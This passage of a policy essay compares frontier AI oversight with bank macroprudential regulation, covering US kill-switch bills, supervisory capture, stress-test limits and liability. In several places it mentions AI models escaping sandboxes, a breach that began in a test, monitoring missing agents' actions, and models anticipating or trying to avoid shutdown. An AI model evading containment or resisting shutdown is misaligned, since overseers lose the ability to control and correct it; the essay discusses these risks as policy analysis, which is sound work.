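The AI Kill Switch Act would also require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems, which is a useful standing protection. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill's definition of an incident excludes structured tests, and the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others. The shutdown power would therefore not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test and involved an unreleased model. Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in that breach.

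Other Democrats want broader powers. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes Senator Maria Cantwell's plan for government testing and independent audits before release. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to oversee it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The law firm expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

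### Capture, costs and political abuse

Supervisors who spend years with one company can start to see the world as its managers do. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its supervisors had missed the danger before the crisis. He found that supervisors deferred too much to banks and that staff were afraid to speak up. Such problems are harder to detect because supervisors promise to keep what they learn confidential.

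Banking has some remedies. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, reassigns its lead examiner at a large bank after at most five years, and Hughes would shorten this to three years for AI. Wills also suggests waiting periods before a supervisor can join a company, several agencies with overlapping duties, and examinations that compare all companies on one subject. Waiting periods are harder to get right in AI, because laboratories pay so well that few experts would give up the chance to work for one in order to become supervisors.

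Rules can also protect large firms from competition. If audits and safety staff cost £50 million a year, they take 0.5% of the budget of a developer that spends £10 billion, but a quarter of the budget of one that spends £200 million. Rep. Obernolte's office says the Frontier Act's spending thresholds avoid this, but they result in lighter rules for a small developer with a dangerous model. The industry has a different complaint, that state laws conflict. Matt Schruers, who runs a technology trade group, said in December that this could drive small services out of some states (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Uniform rules would resolve the conflict whether they were strict or weak.

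A government could also misuse supervision. Supervisors with full access would learn about unreleased models and security flaws, and officials could threaten suspension to punish a critic or demand help with surveillance. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Whatever the merits of those decisions, they explain why Anthropic's draft bill would allow only a judge to order a suspension.

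Under the Frontier Act, the secretary would have to justify an order at a hearing, a court could review it, and Congress would receive a copy. But the secretary is a member of the president's cabinet and would choose the official who oversees the verifiers, so neither would be as independent as a Fed governor. Requiring a judge's approval for every suspension would be politically safer but slower, and according to INSEAD Knowledge, a serious AI emergency needs a response within a day. A law could let officials stop a model immediately for a few days and require a judge's approval for anything longer. The bill's 45 days is too long for a suspension without a judge's approval, since the government could suspend a model for as long as it suspended Anthropic's and lift the order before a court had ruled.

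## Where the comparison fails

Mehta borrows the structure of Basel III while accepting that AI lacks some of the conditions Basel III relies on. An AI developer has no balance sheet of abilities and safeguards for an auditor to check, and no market continuously prices the danger its models pose. AI advances over weeks or quarters, while a credit boom builds over years, so supervisors have less time to reach a judgement. If the protections fail, no central bank can end the emergency by lending money.

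At least four other differences matter as much. AI has no record of large disasters, and some of the harms people fear would be irreparable. Many of the feared harms would fall on people who have no dealings with the developer. A reassuring test result can stop a bank run but not an AI accident.

### The charge of false assurance

Mehta makes the harshest version of the criticism himself. Without those conditions, his scores are estimates built on other estimates, AI may move too fast for supervisors to use them well, and the agencies he would put in charge show little interest in enforcement. A country could end up with ratios, tiers and buffers that look rigorous but protect nobody. That would be worse than having none if they led people to take more risks.

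He answers that he is copying the function of the bank rules, not their form. He says a pilot would calibrate the scores and might show them to be wrong. The pilot would simulate emergencies, such as an insider trying to steal a developer's internal agent or an attacker corrupting the software used in training. Organisers would measure how quickly the expert groups assessed the report, how long the intruder went undetected and whether developers applied the fix.

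The exercises would show whether reports reach the right people in time, but they would reveal little about whether a model with an ECAR of 6 × 10²⁵ is twice as dangerous as one with 3 × 10²⁵, because a staged emergency produces no real harm to compare with the score. A better test of the scores would be to record them for every model before it is used and see later whether the models that scored badly had more accidents. Developers could already try this on the models involved in the incidents of 2026.

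Stress tests can miss serious risks even in banking, where accounts are audited. David Aikman, a former Bank of England economist, made this case in a 2026 article for the Systemic Risk Centre. In the Bank's 2021 stress test, the fall in global growth was about seven standard deviations from the historical average, yet the banks' combined CET1 ratio fell by only five or six percentage points and every major bank passed. Stress tests generally assume that banks can keep borrowing at a higher price, but a shock of similar size in 2020 caused markets to seize up until central banks intervened.

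Aikman thinks the tests have turned into "implicit certification" because the supervisors who run them are also responsible for the banks, so a bad result would reflect badly on the supervisors. He doesn't accuse anyone of rigging the results. The IMF, which doesn't supervise banks, ran a test in October 2020 in which about 30% of the world's most systemically important banks fell below a CET1 ratio of 8%. The two tests covered different banks, so this is only weak evidence that he is right.

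Audited accounts let outsiders challenge false assurance, though they don't prevent it. Aikman could compare the official result with the size of the shock, with events in 2020 and with banks' share prices. Someone who doubted a developer's ARS of 0.8 would have much less to compare it with.

### Harms and safeguards have no common unit

When a bank with £6 of equity loses £2, it has £4 left. The subtraction works because the loss and the protection are both measured in pounds. Equity is also hard to fake, because a balance sheet has to balance. A bank that overstates its equity must also overstate an asset or leave out a debt, and auditors know to look for both.

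An AI developer's protections include hours of testing, monitoring software and staff who can switch a model off, while the harms might be stolen money, a blackout or deaths. Unlike a bank's capital and losses, these have no common unit, so nobody can subtract one from the other. If one developer spends 1,000 more hours on testing and another halves the time it needs to shut a model down, no calculation shows which has added the larger buffer. AI capabilities also have no equivalent of the balancing entries in a bank's accounts, since a developer can copy a model, or a user can get more out of it with a clever prompt, without anything decreasing elsewhere.

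The lack of a common unit like money matters most for the standing buffer and for any attempt to give AI models the equivalent of risk weights. But regulators in other fields manage without one. Building rules rate a fire door by how many minutes it resists a fire, without converting the minutes into pounds. An AI supervisor could likewise set a separate minimum standard for each protection, such as how quickly a developer must be able to cut off a model and how many days a hospital must be able to work without it. A developer couldn't then make up for a slow shutdown with extra testing, which may be an advantage, since the two protect against different failures.

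Bank risk estimates are also less reliable than they look. To set capital requirements for trading, banks estimate how much they could lose on a very bad day. Danielsson and Zhou (2015), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, found that the standard estimates need about half a century of daily data to behave as statistical theory says they should. With 500 days or fewer, the uncertainty was so large that they would hesitate to recommend using the results for important decisions. Regulators use such estimates anyway, with a simple leverage ratio as a backstop. They could use rough estimates for AI too, but they have no equivalent of the leverage ratio.

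### AI has no record of large disasters

Bank regulators size buffers partly from past losses, but AI has had no disaster on the scale that worries people. Jon Danielsson, who directs the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, has spent much of his career showing that banks can't learn much from past losses either.

A typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a systemic banking crisis once every 43 years. Modern financial markets are less than two centuries old, so each country has had only a handful of crises to study. Danielsson and Macrae (2019), in *The dissonance of the short and long term*, describe how analysts instead model daily share prices, which are plentiful, and use the model to estimate an event so rare that it should happen once in 43 years. With about 250 trading days a year, that is one day in 10,750, or a probability of 0.009%. The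 calculation is easy, but it assumes that crises are bigger versions of ordinary bad days.

Danielsson writes in *The one-in-a-thousand-day problem* that banks behave differently in a crisis. On perhaps 999 days in a thousand they try to make a profit, and on the remaining day they try to survive. They then hoard cash and sell at a loss, which they would never normally do, so data from the 999 days can't show how they behave on the other one. A senior decision maker from 2008 told him that people stopped using the models during the crisis.

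An AI regulator would be tempted by the same shortcut, and it could be misled. Minor sandbox escapes are fairly common, so the regulator could count them and extrapolate to a major one. But we may learn little from a model that slips past a filter by accident about one that is trying to avoid being shut down.

The details of each crisis also differ. According to Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, regulators usually learn which data mattered only afterwards. After 2008, regulators realised that banks had kept the safest and the riskiest slices of the mortgage securities they created, and that the banks' risk models were worst for those slices. New rules then change how banks behave, so data from past crises describe a system that no longer exists.

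*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) disputes that crises are so hard to predict, arguing that crashes grow out of identifiable, self-reinforcing processes such as herding and heavy borrowing. It reports that its author's research group gave warnings before American house prices peaked in 2006 and before major falls in Chinese shares. These successes are hard to judge without knowing how many of the group's warnings were false, and Danielsson and Uthemann expect any system that watches for every danger to produce mostly false alarms. If crashes can be predicted this way, AI is at a greater disadvantage, because the method looks for patterns in markets that have crashed many times, and AI has no comparable history.

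Danielsson is pessimistic about predicting crises, but World Commerce Review's *Why do financial crises happen so often?* sets out his view that three weaknesses lie behind almost every crisis since 1763: financial firms borrow too much, everyone wants the safest assets when trouble starts, and nobody can see who is in danger. Regulators can't tell when the next crisis will come, but they know that banks will need capital and cash. AI has no list of weaknesses backed by 260 years of evidence. The accidents of 2026 suggest some entries, such as test environments that leak and monitoring that misses what agents do, but they come from one year and a few developers.

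The lack of a record of past AI crises matters most when regulators must set a number, such as the size of a buffer, the severity of a scenario or the threshold for a surge index. It matters less for a backup system, which needs only an estimate of how long people can wait.

### Some harms have no limit and no repair

Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, and depositors no more than the money in their accounts. The wider damage from a banking crisis is large. Danielsson (2024), in *Discussion — The Puzzling Persistence of Financial Crises*, reports that banking crises cut real GDP by 5.5% on average, and that the median government spends about 16% of GDP on distressed banks. But economies survive these crises and can start growing again, and a government can replace a lost deposit exactly.

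No payment can undo an engineered pandemic, and a developer can't recall a dangerous model once thieves have copied its weights.

The method regulators use to decide how much protection is enough works poorly for AI disasters. By the Basel Committee's original estimates, an extra percentage point of capital pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance of a banking crisis by about 0.14 percentage points. Suppose an AI disaster would cost a hundred times as much as a banking crisis. A safeguard with the same yearly price as that capital would be worth having if it cut the yearly chance of disaster by one in 70,000, but nobody could tell whether it had. As the assumed cost of the disaster rises, the formula justifies almost any safeguard, and the answer depends entirely on a guess about the disaster.

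Financial buffers help banks survive a shock, but the worst AI harms may be impossible to survive or undo. For those cases, a regulator needs rules that prevent the harm, such as a ban on running certain models outside a secure site. Capital and insurance requirements lose the most value in such cases, and any plan that starts after the harm has begun also becomes less useful. This difference doesn't apply to ordinary AI harms such as fraud, and banking crises also do some damage that money can't undo, such as careers that never recover.

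### No one can lend to a misbehaving system

In a panic, a bank has good reason to run before others do. When Archegos failed, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs sold almost at once and mostly avoided losses, while Credit Suisse hesitated. Danielsson argues that rules can't remove this instinct for self-preservation, and may strengthen it by teaching every bank to react to a shock in the same way. A central bank can limit how far prices fall because it can create as much money as the banks want, and banks that know this have less reason to run.

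Neither money nor a promise of support will stop a misbehaving AI model. The nearest equivalent to emergency lending is to switch the model off. Daníelsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, lists reasons this could fail in finance. Other systems may depend on the model, so a shutdown could cause more disruption than it prevents. Several firms' models may be interacting, and a model might anticipate the shutdown and adapt to it. Backup systems address only the first problem.

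Governments could instead reserve computing power and access to the best models, so that hospitals and banks could find and fix software flaws quickly during an attack. This would be useful, but the supply would be limited, and promising it wouldn't calm an attacker the way promising money calms a depositor.

AI has no lender of last resort, and other macroprudential tools have also relied on public support. The 2009 US stress test could be tough because public money backed it, and in 2023 bank buffers reduced the cost of government rescues. In AI, buffers would have to work without a rescue. Mehta also concludes that this makes protections put in place beforehand more important.

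### Markets don't reprice AI developers' risks

Investors trade banks' shares and bonds every day, so regulators can check their own assessments against the prices. In 2021, every major British bank passed the Bank of England's stress test, but one estimate based on share prices suggested that the banks would be £50 billion to £60 billion short of capital after a severe fall in world markets.

A developer's share price wouldn't serve the same purpose because it reflects expected profits. A model that is better at hacking may also be better at programming, so the price could rise as the danger grew. Shareholders would care about harm to strangers only to the extent that they expected to pay for it.

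But the second opinion that banks get is often wrong. Danielsson and Macrae point out that measures of short-term risk were reassuring in 2006. *Confidence Collapse in a Multi-Household, Self-Reflexive DSGE Model* (2019) gives a mathematical reason to distrust any price put on a rare disaster. In its model, an economy tips into crisis when random shocks push it over a barrier, and roughly

*chance of a crisis ∝ e^(−barrier ÷ size of shocks).*

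If the true ratio is 25 and an analyst underestimates the barrier by 10%, the analyst's ratio is 22.5 and the estimated chance is e^2.5, or about 12, times too high. Nobody can measure the barrier to within 10%, so no market can value the risk rationally.

AI therefore lacks a market signal that is useful, though unreliable. Insurance premiums could supply part of it if the law made developers pay for more of the harm they cause. Until then, its absence especially weakens the publication of test results, which works in banking partly because investors punish weak banks, and the release of buffers, which relies on market signs of stress.

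### AI moves faster, and mostly in one direction

Credit booms usually last years, so authorities can give banks up to a year's notice before they raise the countercyclical buffer. If an AI regulator gave a year's notice of a new requirement, and the length of the tasks that agents can complete doubled every six months, agents could complete tasks four times as long as those that prompted the requirement by the time it took effect.

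AI also has no downturn in which regulators could release the buffer, because developers rarely lose an ability once they have it. Mehta replies that the rate of progress varies even if capabilities only rise, citing the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 compared with later generations. Changes in that rate help a regulator decide how often to test new models, but they are no reason to relax controls on existing ones.

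Banking is also getting faster. A crisis can take decades to build up but arrives almost overnight. Daníelsson expects AI to shorten crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours, because banks' AI systems will compete to sell first. He proposes that central banks commit in advance to intervene when prices fall by a set amount. An AI system that accounted for this rule would gain nothing from a strategy that profits only after a bigger fall. Banks could exploit a badly designed rule, so he recommends choosing the triggers carefully.

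AI regulators could borrow the idea of deciding how to respond before an alarm occurs. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for unexplained alarms is a small example. Rapid AI development weakens the countercyclical buffer most, and it makes yearly stress tests and audits out of date. A standing requirement is less affected, provided that it doesn't depend on outdated tests.

### The people at risk are mostly outsiders

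A bank's capital protects the people who lent it money, so they have some reason to insist on it, and large depositors can withdraw their money from a weak bank. People robbed by criminals using an AI model have no contract with its developer to cancel, and may never learn which model the criminals used. The developer's customers may even prefer a model with fewer restrictions.

Suppose a safeguard costs a developer £100 million and would prevent an expected £1 billion of harm to strangers. Society gains from it. But if the courts would make the developer pay for only 5% of the harm, the developer saves £50 million by spending £100 million, so a company that looks only at profit won't buy the safeguard.

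Defenders of the comparison can reply that macroprudential regulation exists to deal with this kind of problem. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, describes the usual justification as being that when one financial firm borrows heavily, it makes other firms' assets riskier without compensating them. The surcharge on the most important banks is meant to protect people who never lent those banks money.

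Macroprudential rules are meant to protect the public, and they can do so by keeping banks solvent, because a bank usually harms outsiders by failing or shrinking quickly. An AI developer, however, can be solvent, profitable and growing while its model harms people all over the world. Capital requirements and plans for winding down a bankrupt developer therefore miss much of the danger. Making developers liable for more of the harm would help, as would requirements that apply regardless of their finances.

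### A reassuring test doesn't stop an accident

The 2009 stress test restored investors' confidence, which removed a cause of the danger because a loss of confidence can itself bring down a bank. Restoring confidence in an AI developer would not fix a flaw in its sandbox.

Good test results can make an AI accident worse. If a hospital gives an AI agent more access to its records because the agent passed a test, any fault the test missed can do more damage.

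FedFin's *The Frightening Similarity Between Key Bridge and Bank Stress Tests* points out that Baltimore's Key Bridge had passed all its stress tests before a container ship brought it down in 2024. Engineers had considered its structure and, after the attacks of September 2001, terrorism, but not a collision with a large ship, although ships had hit American bridges before. FedFin uses the collapse to criticize bank stress tests, which it thinks would matter little in a real emergency, so the problem of tests leaving out a hazard isn't unique to AI.

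Stress tests have other uses. *Stress Testing Governance* (2022) describes how government agencies use them for threats that leave too little time to prevent large-scale harm once they appear, and notes that engineers, doctors and armed forces use them too. Such tests are valuable because they let people find and fix a weakness or practise a response, and AI tests can do both.

### What better measurement could mend

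Some of the eight differences come from missing information, and others would remain even if regulators could measure everything about an AI model.

| Difference | Would better measurement help? | What else it would take |
|---|---|---|
| No common unit | Yes, by giving each safeguard its own standard measure | Outside auditors |
| No market prices | Yes, by giving insurers and investors something to price | Liability for harm |
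| Speed | Yes, if testing is continuous | Limits agreed in advance |
| No record of disasters | Only for smaller harms | Generous margins for the rest |
| Unlimited or irreparable harm | No | Prevention |
| No lender of last resort | No | Backups and tested ways to contain a model |
| Harm to outsiders | No | Changes in the law |
| Tests don't stop accidents | No | Fixing the faults that tests find |

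Three of the four limits Mehta lists are in the rows marked yes, and his reply that the scores are instruments to be improved fairly answers those three. It doesn't address the lack of a lender of last resort, or the irreparable harms he leaves off the list. Measurement mainly helps regulators make better decisions before an accident, while most of the remaining differences concern what happens after one begins and who pays for it.

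Mehta notes that bank regulators needed decades of reports before they could measure the links between large banks, and that nobody yet has comparable measurements for AI. He suggests tracking what developers have in common, including model designs, training data, cloud providers, testing software and staff who move between them. A regulator could begin with a simple warning sign, such as the same trick defeating the safeguards of two developers within a month. The regulator wouldn't need to predict the trick, but both developers would need to report it. Mehta's scheme relies on the major laboratories complying, and one that refused would be missing from every measurement.
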